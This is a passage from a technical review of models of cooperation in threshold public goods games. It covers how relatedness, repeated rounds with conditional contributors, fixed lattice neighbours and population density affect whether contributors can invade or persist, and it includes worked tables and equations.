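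Schonmann and colleagues conclude that coexistence should be common, because many species reach the levels needed for invasion but few reach those needed for takeover. The invasion levels they call modest, below 10 per cent, occur only where benefits are many times the cost. At b = 2c, the level needed is about a third. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) are more cautious about cooperation in humans. In *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, they model a related kind of cooperation, in which individuals contribute only if others do, and predict that it evolves only if social groups are small and relatedness within ethnolinguistic groups is at the high end of empirical estimates.

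It is also uncertain how far the results extend to other kinds of population. Schonmann and colleagues show that the conditions don't change if groups compete only occasionally, for instance in rare conflicts, provided that altruists incur their cost only then. They also argue that the conditions hold if every group leaves exactly one descendant group, as long as group size can vary slightly. This argument is hard to reconcile with Schonmann and Boyd's model, in which crowding can greatly raise the benefit that rare altruists need. The table is therefore most reliable for populations in which successful groups can spread well beyond their own neighbourhood.

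### When most of the group must contribute

With N = 10, M = 8, b = 2 and c = 1, altruists need much higher relatedness to invade than to resist free riders. Rare altruists break even when half of them live in groups with at least eight altruists. Those altruists must all be kin, so this takes a relatedness of 64.2 per cent. Three related free riders are enough to make a group fail, because they leave only seven contributors. At a relatedness of 22.1 per cent, half of all rare free riders live in failing groups and earn nothing, while the other half earn 2. Their average is 1, the same as the contributors' net payoff.

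When relatedness is between 22.1 and 64.2 per cent, a population of free riders and a population of contributors can therefore both resist invasion. Which one exists depends on history, because an invasion barrier separates them. In very large groups where four-fifths of members must contribute, with b = 2c and a relatedness of 50 per cent, the barrier is at a contributor share of about 49 per cent.

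Higher benefits make invasion easier, and with benefits of 101 and 200 the thresholds for invasion and takeover reverse order. Altruists then invade when relatedness exceeds 16.1 per cent, form a stable mixture up to 22.1 per cent, and take over at that point.

When contributors and free riders receive the same benefit, contributors can invade if Pr(K ≥ M) exceeds c/b and can resist free riders if Pr(K ≥ N−M+1) exceeds c/b. Resisting free riders at a threshold of M therefore takes exactly as much relatedness as invading at a threshold of N−M+1. If M is less than (N+1)/2, invading takes less relatedness than resisting, so there is a range of relatedness in which contributors can invade but can't eliminate free riders. If M is greater than (N+1)/2, resisting takes less, and there is a range in which whichever type is common can keep the other out. If M equals (N+1)/2, invading and resisting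 take the same relatedness.

### Coexistence below the invasion level

Altruists can sometimes persist at a level of relatedness too low for them to invade. The equation for the equilibrium share makes this easiest to see in large groups. Write y = M/N for the fraction of the group that must contribute and λ = 2μN, which equals 1/R − 1. The fraction of contributors in a group then follows a beta distribution, and when both types receive b, the difference between the two chances of success reduces to

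$$P_C(x)-P_F(x)=\frac{\Gamma(\lambda+1)}{\Gamma(\lambda x+1)\,\Gamma(\lambda(1-x)+1)}\;y^{\lambda x}(1-y)^{\lambda(1-x)} .$$

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers between the integers, with Γ(n+1) = n!. At x = 0 the expression is (1−y)<sup>λ</sup>, the earlier formula for invasion in large groups. At x = 1 it is y<sup>λ</sup>, so contributors resist free riders if y<sup>λ</sup> exceeds c/b. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the logarithm of the expression curves downwards, so the expression has a single peak, as the pivot probability does in random groups.

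If the peak is above c/b but both ends are below it, there is a barrier and a stable mixture. When a fifth of a very large group must contribute and c/b = 0.1, the equilibria are:

| Relatedness R | Invasion barrier | Stable shares of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0 |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0 and 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0 and 0.31 |
| 10% | none | 0.40 |
| 20% | none | 0.57 |
| 30% | none | 0.75 |
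| 50% | none | 1 |

Rare altruists can invade once relatedness passes 8.8 per cent, and their share then climbs to about 38 per cent. If relatedness later falls to 5 per cent, which is too low for them to invade, their share declines only to 31 per cent. They disappear once relatedness falls to about 1 per cent, and they can't invade again until it rises back above 8.8 per cent.

### When groups stop being families

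Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm (2022), in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, apply this dependence on history to human evolution. They suggest that cooperation first spread when people hunted mostly with relatives, which made contributors common enough for cooperation to last as groups came to include more strangers. Others had made this argument in words or with simulations, and Kristensen and colleagues turned it into a model that they could analyse with equations.

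Their population is infinite, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy exactly. Each group plays a threshold game once, and all offspring then join a common pool, so relatives don't compete with one another in particular. New groups form one member at a time. The level of kin recruitment, h, is the expected proportion of recruits who are related to someone already in the group. Three rules determine who joins:

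- A randomly chosen leader recruits everyone, picking a relative with probability h and a stranger otherwise. Accounts of foraging bands among the Nambikwara of Brazil inspired this rule.
- A randomly chosen current member makes each new recruitment, again picking a relative with probability h.
- Every current member attracts its own kin with equal strength, while the group as a whole attracts strangers with a fixed strength. As the group grows, each new recruit is therefore more likely to be kin.

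Kristensen and colleagues' main examples have groups of eight. In both, contributors to a successful hunt receive 2 and free riders receive 3, which corresponds to b = 3 and c = 1. In one example the hunt needs five contributors and a failed attempt costs each of them 1. In the other it needs four, and a failed attempt costs only 0.5. The article gives its results as curves, but the formulas of Kristensen and colleagues for leader-driven groups yield these critical values, with the corresponding relatedness in brackets:

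| | Five needed, failure costs 1 | Four needed, failure costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare altruists invade above | h = 0.49 (R = 30%) | h = 0.30 (R = 14%) |
| Common altruists resist free riders above | h = 0.395 (R = 22%) | h = 0.49 (R = 30%) |
| Altruists can persist above | h = 0.12 (R = 4%) | any h |

If five hunters are needed and kin recruitment (h) starts above 0.49, altruists invade and take over. If h then declines, they hold the whole population until it falls below 0.395, when free riders can enter. At h = 0.3, altruists still make up about 82 per cent of the population. Their share falls to about 58 per cent as h approaches 0.12, and below that level they die out. Raising h slightly doesn't bring them back. It must rise above 0.49 again, or enough altruists must arrive together for their share to grow.

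If only four hunters are needed and failure has a low cost, altruists survive even after kin recruitment ends. Random groups then have a barrier at an altruist share of about 0.30 and a stable share of about 0.47, so a population that arrives from higher levels of h settles at the stable share. If failure has the full cost of 1, altruists would be lost, because the pivot probability in random groups of eight peaks at 0.294, below the c/b ratio of one third. The peak is the same whether four or five must contribute. Whether cooperation among relatives could outlast the change to random groups therefore depends on the cost of a failed hunt, which is hard to establish for prehistoric hunters.

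Group size matters for the same reason. With a full cost of failure and a threshold of half the group, altruists can persist in random groups of six but not of eight. Kristensen and colleagues found that altruists need more kin recruitment both to invade and to persist in larger groups when the threshold stays at half.

All three recruitment rules give the same general pattern, but the leader-driven rule favours altruists most. A stranger recruited by the leader brings nobody else, whereas under the other rules a stranger may bring in relatives who are also free riders. In very large groups, even the largest family is a negligible fraction of the group when a randomly chosen member recruits each newcomer, but it keeps a roughly constant fraction under the other two rules. The results are similar for steep S-shaped benefit curves, although altruists may no longer persist in random groups if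 the curve is too gentle.

The evidence for the historical sequence is indirect. Kristensen and colleagues note that early humans moved materials about 13 kilometres before 1.6 million years ago but hundreds of kilometres after 130,000 years ago, which suggests growing contact beyond the family. But we can't tell from how far stone travelled who hunted with whom, or whether relatedness within hunting groups fell quickly or slowly. Kristensen and colleagues also cite studies in which the returns from hunting follow an S-shaped curve as more hunters join. These studies support the payoff rule more directly than they support the order of events.

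The model treats the decline in kin recruitment as imposed from outside, although contributors who do well with strangers might seek out more of them. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that this could speed up the decline. Leaders in the model are chosen at random, while Nambikwara leaders gain their position through reputation. The model also leaves out the evolution of the mental abilities that hunting together requires, and it assumes that people can recognize their relatives. If relatives instead stay together because few individuals move away, crowding could prevent altruists from invading.

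## Repeated group tasks and conditional contributors

Animals that live together usually face the same task many times, so a contributor whose group has just failed can stop before it loses any more. Models of this behavior include conditional contributors and free riders. A conditional contributor contributes in the first round, and in later rounds only if at least a fraction θ of the group contributed in the previous round. In a group of N, the threshold is M = θN contributors. Free riders never contribute. In a pair where both must contribute, the conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

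Schonmann and colleagues point out that an animal can contribute conditionally without recognizing individuals or remembering who did what. It can simply continue an activity that left it better off and drop one that left it worse off.

### A repeated threshold game is still a threshold game

Suppose a group plays the threshold game T times. If it has fewer than M conditional contributors, they fail once and stop. Otherwise they succeed in every round.

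| Contributors in the group | Total payoff to a contributor | Total payoff to a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than M | −c | 0 |
| M or more | T(b−c) | Tb |

As Schonmann and colleagues note, these are the payoffs of a single threshold game. A contributor still loses c if the group fails, but success now gives a contributor a benefit of T(b−c)+c and a free rider a benefit of Tb. With b = 2 and c = 1, ten rounds give the benefits of 11 and 20 used in earlier examples, and a hundred rounds give 101 and 200.

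The advantage comes from stopping after a failure. If contributors kept contributing, repetition would multiply every payoff by T and not change the direction of selection. When they stop, they lose only c/T per round from a failed attempt, so the game resembles one with an almost complete refund.

In random groups, repetition lowers the invasion barrier but never removes it, because a lone conditional contributor loses c in the first round and never gets it back. For groups of five that need three contributors, with c/b = 0.2, the barrier falls from 24 per cent in a single round to 4.8 per cent with 20 rounds, 2.1 per cent with 100 and 0.65 per cent with 1,000.

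Relatives can get it past this obstacle. Let S be the chance that a rare contributor's group contains at least M of its kin, itself included. Its average payoff is then S·T(b−c) − (1−S)c, which is positive if

$$T>\frac{c}{b-c}\left(\frac{1}{S}-1\right).$$

In groups of ten that need four contributors, with b = 2 and c = 1, the relatedness needed for invasion falls from about a third in the one-shot game to 1.7 per cent with 300 rounds. Contributors can then invade even if six of the ten members migrate every generation. If eight must contribute, the relatedness needed is still 12.3 per cent with 300 rounds.

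### The number of rounds needed for invasion

For large groups, the distribution of kin gives S = (1−θ)<sup>1/R−1</sup>. Schonmann and Boyd used this to derive a rule that also covers tasks whose payoffs vary with the number of contributors. Let L be a contributor's loss in the first round when almost nobody else contributes, and let G be its gain per round when exactly a fraction θ contributes. If group size is fixed, rare conditional contributors invade when

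$$T>\frac{L}{G}\left[(1-\theta)^{-(1/R-1)}-1\right].$$

The rule uses only these two payoffs because the chance of having a given number of kin in the group falls steeply as that number rises. Most contributors in failing groups have very few kin there, so they lose about L, and most successful groups are only just above the threshold, so their contributors gain about G. In the threshold game, L is c and G is b−c, so the rule gives the previous condition.

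Relatedness and the threshold enter only through the bracket, which is extremely sensitive to both:

| Relatedness R | Fraction θ that must contribute | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.2 | 18 |
| 7% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 7% | 0.4 | 887 |
| 7% | 0.5 | 10,015 |
| 4% | 0.1 | 12 |
| 3% | 0.1 | 29 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 174 |

For a hunt with b = 4 and c = 1, L/G is one third. At a relatedness of 7 per cent, contributors need about six hunts if a fifth of the group must take part, but more than 3,300 if half must. An error of one percentage point in relatedness can also greatly change the required number of rounds. With θ = 0.1, the number is six times as high at 2 per cent as at 3 per cent.

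Schonmann and Boyd tested the rule in simulations of 100,000 groups, in which conditional contributors started at 0.1 per cent of the population. A contributor lost 0.5 in a failed first round and gained 0.7 in each successful round, while a free rider in a successful group gained 1 per round. They measured relatedness in the simulated population, calculated the critical T from the rule, and compared it with the T at which the two types had equal fitness in the simulation. Some runs included local crowding, which lowers the effective gain G. Five of the ten cases were:

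| Usual group size | θ | Measured relatedness | Local crowding | Predicted critical T | Observed critical T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2 | 11.6% | yes | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 6.6% | yes | 27.3 | 35.3 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 6.2% | no | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| 120 | 0.15 | 4.4% | yes | 39.9 | 48.2 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 2.7% | no | 31.1 | 42.7 |

In four more cases, contributors needed between 6 and 18 per cent more rounds than predicted. In the tenth case, crowding was so strong that the rule predicted no invasion for any number of rounds, and none occurred in the simulation. The rule therefore predicts the right order of magnitude but usually underestimates the number of rounds needed, with observed values up to 37 per cent above the prediction.

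Schonmann and Boyd attribute the errors to chance, which has a large effect when contributors are rare. The runs with groups of 80 started with only about 8,000 contributors, and the theory predicts that just a dozen or so groups would have had enough of them together. But chance alone should produce errors in both directions. When they used the full distribution of kin instead of the simple rule, the prediction was too low in all nine cases where invasion was possible. Lengthening one run from 100 to 1,000 generations barely changed the observed value, from 26.9 to 26.3. The theory may therefore be missing something systematic at these group sizes.

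### The repeated linear game

N. V. Joshi (1987) and Boyd and Richerson (1988) independently studied conditional contribution in a linear game. In each round a contributor gives up c, and its companions share a benefit of b equally. Contributors continue only if at least a of their N−1 companions contributed, so the strategy adds a threshold, which theorists call a trigger, to a task that has none.

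Whether these contributors are strong altruists depends on the trigger. In groups of ten with b = 3 and c = 1, a contributor breaks even in a round when three companions also contribute. Suppose contributors continue only if at least three companions contributed in the previous round. A free rider with exactly three contributing companions earns 1 in the first round, and then those companions stop. If it contributed instead, all four would continue, but it would earn 0 in every round. With fewer than three contributing companions, it would lose c by contributing, and with more than three, it would lose Tc over the T rounds. Contributing therefore lowers its payoff regardless of how many companions contribute or how many rounds there are.

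With a trigger of four companions, the pivotal individual earns T/3 by contributing and 4/3 by free riding, so it gains from contributing if there are more than four rounds. In general, Schonmann and colleagues show that conditional contributors are strong altruists for every T if the trigger fraction a/(N−1) is at most c/b. If the trigger is higher, they stop being strong altruists once T is large enough. (In the repeated threshold game, as in the one-shot version, they never are when b exceeds c.)

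The distinction matters in random groups, where strong altruists always die out. Joshi found stable mixtures in such groups, as did Boyd and Richerson, but these mixtures are possible only with the higher triggers, and neither study found that contributors could invade when rare. Boyd and Richerson then added relatedness, but they assumed independent kin, which implies that contributors in large groups need R to exceed c/b even with thousands of rounds.

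The actual distribution of kin gives a much lower requirement. Take a large group whose trigger is at the break-even point c/b. The first round brings a rare contributor bR − c on average, as in Hamilton's rule. Later rounds happen only in groups above break-even, and averaged over all rare contributors, each is worth bR(1−c/b)<sup>1/R</sup>. Contributors therefore invade if

$$(T-1)\,R\left(1-\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/R}>\frac{c}{b}-R .$$

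(Schonmann and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round in their preprint, although their curves use the correct equation.) For large T, the critical relatedness is approximately

$$R\approx\frac{-\ln(1-c/b)}{\ln T}.$$

For groups of 50 with b = 3c and a trigger of 16 companions, just below break-even, Schonmann and colleagues calculated the exact requirement:

| Rounds T | Relatedness needed to invade | Large-T approximation | Migrants per group per generation |
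|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | – | 1.0 |
| 10 | 17.0% | 17.6% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 6.2 |

These contributors are strong altruists, yet they can invade even with several migrants per group per generation. They take over only if relatedness reaches about 31 per cent, a level that hardly changes with T. When they invade at lower relatedness, they settle into a mixture with free riders.

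Repetition helps much less in large groups than in pairs. Two tit-for-tat players need a relatedness of only c/(T(b−c)+c), which is 0.5 per cent for b = 3c and T = 100 rounds. This requirement falls almost in proportion to 1/T because one relative is enough to keep cooperation going. In a large group, many relatives must be present at once, and the requirement falls only with the logarithm of T.

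A lower trigger doesn't always make invasion easier in the linear game. In groups of 18 with b = 3c, contributors that continue with only four other contributors lose 0.29c per round in groups that just reach the trigger. With 100 rounds, they need a relatedness of 13.5 per cent to invade, more than contributors in the groups of 50 need. Because of such losses, the Schonmann and Boyd rule requires G to be positive. When the trigger is at break-even, G is zero and the rule would require infinitely many rounds, but contributors can still invade because groups above the trigger make a net gain that the rule leaves out.

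### How plausible are hundreds of rounds?

Real animals probably don't give up after one failure. If they try ten times before quitting, they lose ten times as much in groups with too few contributors. Schonmann and colleagues interpret T as the number of repetitions divided by the number of failed attempts before a contributor quits. They suppose that early humans hunted collectively 50 times a year over an adult life of 20 years and that contributors quit after about ten failures, which gives 50 × 20/10 = 100 effective rounds. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how soon prehistoric hunters gave up.

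*Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* combines such numbers with estimates of relatedness. In its model, people live in bands drawn at random from an ethnolinguistic group, which consists of several hundred to a few thousand people who share a language and customs. Two published genetic estimates of relatedness within these groups are about 1 per cent (Langergraber and colleagues in 2011) and 7 per cent (Bowles in 2006). A classic model by Joseph Birdsell, with groups of 500 and 5 per cent migration, implies 2 per cent.

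The uncertainty about relatedness is enough to change the conclusion. The next table applies the study's formulas to a repeated linear game with b = 4c, in which contributors keep a share of what they produce:

| Band size | Contributors needed to continue | Rounds needed at R = 7% | At R = 2% | At R = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 96 | 400 |
| 10 | 8 | 810 | 2 million | 200 million |
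| 40 | 10 | 56 | 37,000 | 5 million |

Boyd and his co-authors consider more than 100 rounds reasonable for food sharing but less plausible for warfare. With that many rounds, contributors who need two others to contribute could invade in small bands at a relatedness of 2 per cent or more. In bands of 40, they would need relatedness near the top of the range, even if only a quarter of the band had to contribute. Strategies that require most of the band to contribute have almost no chance of invading. If the benefit is only twice the cost (b = 2c), contributors who continue when only three in a band of ten contribute can't invade at these levels of relatedness, however many rounds there are, because their net payoff is negative in most of the groups that carry on.

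The study describes its results as a best case, in which selection is weak and cooperative groups can grow without much crowding. If selection acted faster than migration and chance, people would compete mainly within their own ethnolinguistic group, where the model's bands form at random and so don't bring relatives together. Random band formation is also a simplification, although the distribution of contributors changes little if at least half of each band's members move every generation. Bands that kept more relatives together would make invasion easier.

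Errors could be a more serious problem, because the basic models assume that a group with enough contributors succeeds in every round. In the simulated groups of 80, the threshold was 16 contributors. If each contributor misses one round in a hundred through illness or bad luck, a group with exactly 16 falls short in 15 per cent of rounds. Contributors who quit after one shortfall would then stop after about seven rounds on average, however large T is, whereas the simulations without crowding required about 23 rounds. Many successful groups would be vulnerable to such errors while contributors are rare, because most would be only just above the threshold.

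If contributors quit only after two shortfalls in a row, the same group lasts about 52 rounds, but contributors in groups that never had enough members lose 2c instead of c. Groups with small thresholds are also less fragile. For example, a group with exactly three contributors, each missing one round in a hundred, lasts about 34 rounds even if they quit after the first shortfall. Schonmann and colleagues expect noisy feedback to make contributors near the threshold try a few times before giving up, but they don't work out how errors would change the conditions for invasion.

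Reciprocity is very rare among non-human vertebrates that live in groups, as Boyd and his colleagues acknowledge, even though many of these species should meet the mild conditions for tit-for-tat in pairs. Enough rounds and relatedness may therefore not guarantee reciprocity, perhaps because the necessary behaviour is hard to evolve in the first place.

Even where conditional contribution can invade, it may not explain cooperation by nearly everyone. The low triggers that make invasion feasible lead to stable mixtures in which most individuals free ride. Schonmann and Boyd compare this to public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. But among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, virtually all men take part in warfare without formal institutions to compel them. Schonmann and Boyd suggest that conditional punishment explains such cases better. Punishers give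 up some of their own payoff to penalize free riders and continue only if enough others do the same, so punishment is itself a repeated threshold game. A few punishers can be enough to make the whole group contribute, so punishment can invade at a low threshold and still produce a high level of cooperation.

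## Fixed neighbours, changing density and competing groups

Cells in a biofilm or a tumour hardly move, so they keep interacting with the same few neighbours, and their daughter cells settle beside them. Models represent this with a lattice or another fixed network. Each individual occupies one site, plays the game with those around it, and sometimes copies a neighbour that earned more. Because a strategy spreads only to adjacent sites, contributors end up next to other contributors. Rare contributors can then interact with copies of themselves, as they do under low migration, but they also compete with those copies for space.

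### How a cluster reaches the threshold

Czárán and Scheuring (2022), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, simulated a square grid on which each individual plays a nine-player game with its eight nearest neighbours. Suppose the benefit requires four contributors among the nine. Four scattered contributors each lose c. If the same four form a two-by-two block, each has the other three as neighbours, so all of them earn b−c. The 12 free riders around the block have at most two contributors in their groups, so they earn nothing.

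A low threshold makes the block easier to exploit. If M = 2, eight of the 12 surrounding free riders also receive b, and they do better than the contributors. If M = 5, the block has too few contributors to reach the threshold.

Along the straight edge of a large patch, a contributor's group contains six contributors, and the facing free rider's group contains three. When M is 4, 5 or 6, the contributor earns b−c and the free rider earns nothing, so the patch tends to expand. At lower thresholds both receive the benefit and at higher thresholds neither does, so in either case the free rider earns c more than the contributor and the patch tends to shrink.

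Patches in the simulations had corners and gaps, and copying involved chance, so the results were less clear-cut. With c/b = 0.15 and no movement, contributors were scarce at M = 2, coexisted with free riders at thresholds of 3 to 5, and could eliminate them at 6 and 7. At those high thresholds, a free rider with more than N−M free-riding neighbours gets nothing, so patches of free riders stay small and can vanish by chance. With c/b at 0.20 or above, free riders won at the high thresholds.

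Movement breaks up the clusters. When Czárán and Scheuring let neighbours swap places about once every five updates, free riders also won at the high thresholds when c/b was 0.15. With M = 4 and c/b above 0.15, contributors always disappeared above about 0.3 swaps per update.

The strength of selection also affected how many players contributed, although in an infinite population with random groups it changes only the speed of evolution. At M = 4, weak selection produced more contributors when the cost of contributing was low, and strong selection produced more when it was high. Strong selection splits large patches into small ones. When the cost is low, this lets free riders establish themselves in more places among the contributors. When the cost is high, strong selection keeps clusters of contributors compact, so the pieces that break off are more often large enough to reach the threshold.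 The effect appeared in the simulations but not in an approximation based on pairs of neighbours, because the approximation ignores the shapes of clusters.

### Why intermediate thresholds do best on lattices

In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010), each player took part in N games at once, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and contributors lost c in every game. A player passed its strategy to a random neighbour with a probability that rose with its payoff advantage over that neighbour. The simulations had between 10,000 and a million players, half of them contributors at the start.

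Szolnoki and Perc used groups of 5 to 25. To compare thresholds, they set b at 0.6Nc, which is 3c in the smallest groups and 15c in the largest. Contributors were most common at an intermediate threshold on both square and triangular lattices, but in random groups with high costs, intermediate thresholds are the worst for contributors.

The edge of a patch again helps explain the result. In groups of five, a contributor at a straight edge belongs to groups with 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1 contributors, and the free rider facing it belongs to groups with 4, 1, 1, 1 and 0. If M is 2, 3 or 4, the contributor earns 4b−5c and the free rider earns b, so the contributor earns more when b exceeds 1.67c. If M is 1 or 5, the contributor earns more only when b exceeds 5c. At b = 3c, straight edges therefore advance when M is 2, 3 or 4 and retreat when M is 1 or 5.

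This calculation overestimates how well contributors do at ragged edges. For the linear game, it implies that they need b above 2.3c, but in simulations they disappear when b is below 3.5c.

Szolnoki and Perc showed results for three thresholds in groups of 25. At M = 2, nearly every contributor was in successful groups, but contributors gained little from clustering and remained a moderate share of the population. At M = 17, isolated contributors soon disappeared, while clusters above the threshold spread until contributors were a large majority. At M = 22, contributors died out within about 100 rounds of updating, because even one contributor switching to free riding could take a cluster below the threshold.

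At M = 17, clustering let contributors spread on the lattice from a starting share of half. They would have died out from that share in random groups, where the invasion barrier for N = 25 and b = 15c is 53 per cent contributors. The simulations don't show whether contributors could also have spread on the lattice from a few mutants. The failure at M = 22 may also depend partly on the starting share, since Czárán and Scheuring had to start with 80 per cent contributors at their highest threshold.

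Clustering is only one reason why contributors become more common as the threshold rises from a low level. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* finds the same rise in a lattice model and in an approximation that assumes complete mixing. In the lattice model, free riders take over abruptly once the threshold is too close to the neighbourhood size.

### How the updating rule changes the result

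Formulas for games on networks usually come from pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores larger patterns. As Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, explain, it assumes an infinite population, weak selection, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and no triangles of mutual neighbours. With N−1 neighbours each, the chance that a contributor's neighbour also contributes settles at

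$$u=\frac{1+(N-3)x}{N-2}.$$

In groups of five this is one third even when contributors are extremely rare.

Li, Broom and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations*, applied this method to the threshold game under death-birth updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the site. They solved the case in which everyone must contribute (M = N). Contributors then increase when

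$$u^{N-1}>\frac{N-1}{N-2}\cdot\frac{c}{b},$$

whereas in random groups they increase when x<sup>N−1</sup> exceeds c/b. Clustering helps because u is larger than x, but competition between neighbours multiplies the cost ratio by (N−1)/(N−2).

Which effect is stronger depends on the cost. For N = 5 and c/b = 0.2, fixed neighbours lower the barrier from 0.669 to 0.578. At c/b = 0.6, they raise it from 0.880 to 0.919. When c/b is above 0.75, contributors die out from any starting share, which doesn't happen in random groups as long as c is below b. Li and colleagues concluded that population structure doesn't always help cooperation. Rare contributors can invade, but only if b exceeds (N−1)(N−2)<sup>N−2</sup> times c, which is 108 times c in groups of five.

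Requiring everyone to contribute is the hardest case for rare contributors. Extending the calculation to lower thresholds requires knowing which individuals compete. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) show in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* that individuals compete with their immediate neighbours under pairwise comparison, where one individual may copy a neighbour after comparing payoffs. Under death-birth updating, they compete with individuals two steps away.

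In groups of five with M = 3 under pairwise comparison, a rare contributor shares two of its five groups with a free-riding neighbour, and both receive any benefit from those two. The contributor's other three groups are centred on its other neighbours. Each succeeds if the neighbour at its centre contributes (probability 1/3) and at least one of that neighbour's three remaining neighbours does too (19/27). The contributor therefore gains 3 × (19/81)b, or 0.70b, over its rival and contributes 5c, so it invades if c/b is below 0.141. Under death-birth updating, it shares only one group with its rival, which raises the limit to 0.215.

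The same calculation for every threshold in groups of five gives the cost ratios below which rare contributors invade:

| Threshold M | Random groups | Fixed neighbours, pairwise comparison | Fixed neighbours, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 2 | never | 0.200 | 0.356 |
| 3 | never | 0.141 | 0.215 |
| 4 | never | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 5 | never | 0.007 | 0.009 |

As in groups of relatives, the limits for resisting rare free riders are the same numbers in reverse order. At c/b = 0.2 under death-birth updating, contributors can invade at M = 1 and M = 2 but can't keep free riders out. At M = 4 and M = 5 they can keep free riders out but can't invade. They invade and take over only at M = 3. The middle threshold is again the most favourable, which agrees with the lattice simulations.

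With fixed neighbours and pairwise comparison, the same game (M = 3, c/b = 0.2) has a barrier at 0.156 and a stable share at 0.844, compared with 0.240 and 0.760 in random groups. But the highest cost ratio at which contributors can persist falls from 0.375 in random groups to 0.274. Under death-birth updating, it rises to 0.415. Fixed neighbours can therefore help or harm contributors at the same cost, depending on how individuals replace one another.

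In the linear game with groups of five, contributors need b to exceed 5c under pairwise comparison, the same as in random groups, and 3.57c under death-birth updating. The lattice simulations used pairwise copying, but contributors survived in them with b as low as about 3.5c because selection was strong enough for clusters to do better than the weak-selection formula predicts.

### Contributions of variable size

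*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* uses the same kind of network and death-birth updating, but individuals can contribute any amount from 0 to 1. If a group's contributions add up to τ, each member receives

$$B(\tau)=\frac{b}{1+e^{-s(\tau-M)}},$$

a logistic curve like the earlier one, with steepness s and its steepest point at the threshold M. Mutants contribute only slightly more or less than everyone else, so what matters is the slope B′ at the current total. If everyone contributes x, larger contributions spread when

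$$(N+2)\,B'(Nx)>Nc .$$

In random groups the condition would be B′(Nx) > c, so fixed neighbours make larger contributions somewhat easier to evolve.

The slope falls off equally on both sides of M, so contributions grow only while the group's total is within a certain distance of the threshold. The lower end of this range is a barrier and the upper end is a stable level. With N = 5, s = 5 and c/b = 0.2, the range extends 0.70 either side of M:

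- At M = 0.5, the lower end is below zero. Contributions rise from nothing and stop at 0.24 each.
- At M = 2.5, there is a barrier at 0.36 and a stable level at 0.64.
- At M = 4.5, the upper end is beyond the largest possible total. Contributions fall to zero if they start below 0.76 and rise to the maximum if they start above it.

At a stable level between 0 and 1, everyone contributes the same amount, so the population isn't a mixture of contributors and free riders. Simulations on a lattice of 10,000 individuals matched the analysis, but like it they used death-birth updating and small mutations, so they didn't test whether a mutant that contributes much more than its neighbours could get past the barrier.

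### When the population becomes sparse

Group size often depends on how crowded the habitat is. Károlyi and Scheuring (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*, modelled a well-mixed population in a habitat with a fixed number of sites. The winner of a comparison between two random individuals places an offspring on a random site, and the offspring survives only if the site is empty. Individuals die at a rate d. If n is the fraction of occupied sites, then

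$$\frac{dn}{dt}=n(1-n)-dn,$$

so occupancy settles at 1−d, whatever strategies the population contains.

An individual plays with the occupants of N−1 other sites. An empty site adds nothing to the number of contributors, so it has the same effect on the threshold as a free rider. The old gain function therefore still applies if x is replaced by y, the fraction of all sites that contributors occupy. The share of contributors in the population is y/(1−d). Dividing the earlier barrier and stable share by 1−d gives the new ones, and contributors take over if the stable share would exceed 1. For N = 5, M = 3 and c/b = 0.2:

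| Death rate d | Occupied sites | Barrier | Stable shares of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.240 | 0 and 0.760 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.267 | 0 and 0.844 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.300 | 0 and 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.481 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.801 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.8 | 20% | none | 0 |

The two types coexist only while d is below 0.24. Between 0.24 and 0.76, contributors take over if they start above the barrier. At higher death rates groups have so few members that even a population of contributors reaches the threshold too rarely to cover the cost, and a mutant free rider can invade. (The printed formula for the maximum gain omits the binomial coefficient, but these values follow from the gain function itself.)

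The share of contributors can rise while groups succeed less often. At the stable mixture with no empty sites, a contributor's group succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With half the sites empty, everyone contributes, but a contributor's group succeeds only 69 per cent of the time. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest that a rising share of contributors could warn of a sudden collapse. If one contributor is enough for a group to succeed, no collapse occurs at any density.

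Simulations with 5,000 sites closely matched the equations. In one example with N = 6, M = 3 and c/b = 0.2, contributors died out at d = 0.73. That simulation started with 50 per cent contributors, below the barrier of about 73 per cent given by the same equations, so contributors could have persisted from a higher starting share.

They also let group size vary at random around 12. This variation raised the stable share of contributors as long as the smallest groups had at least M members. Once some groups had fewer than M members and so could not succeed, more variation lowered the share. They found this effect only by simulation.

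All these results assume that competing individuals come from different groups and that members don't have to divide the benefit, as they would with meat.

In this model density affects the game, with no feedback from the game to density. Károlyi and Scheuring describe a 2006 model by Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli that includes this feedback in the linear game. As free riders spread, reproduction falls and groups shrink. A contributor in a small enough group gets back more than it gave, so contributors recover and density rises again. This can produce lasting coexistence or cycles, though the population can also go extinct. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* (2016) extends this feedback to benefits that grow faster or slower with each contribution, and finds again that low density favours contributors and high density favours free riders. With a threshold M of two or more, the recovery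 would be limited, since a group with fewer than M members can't succeed.

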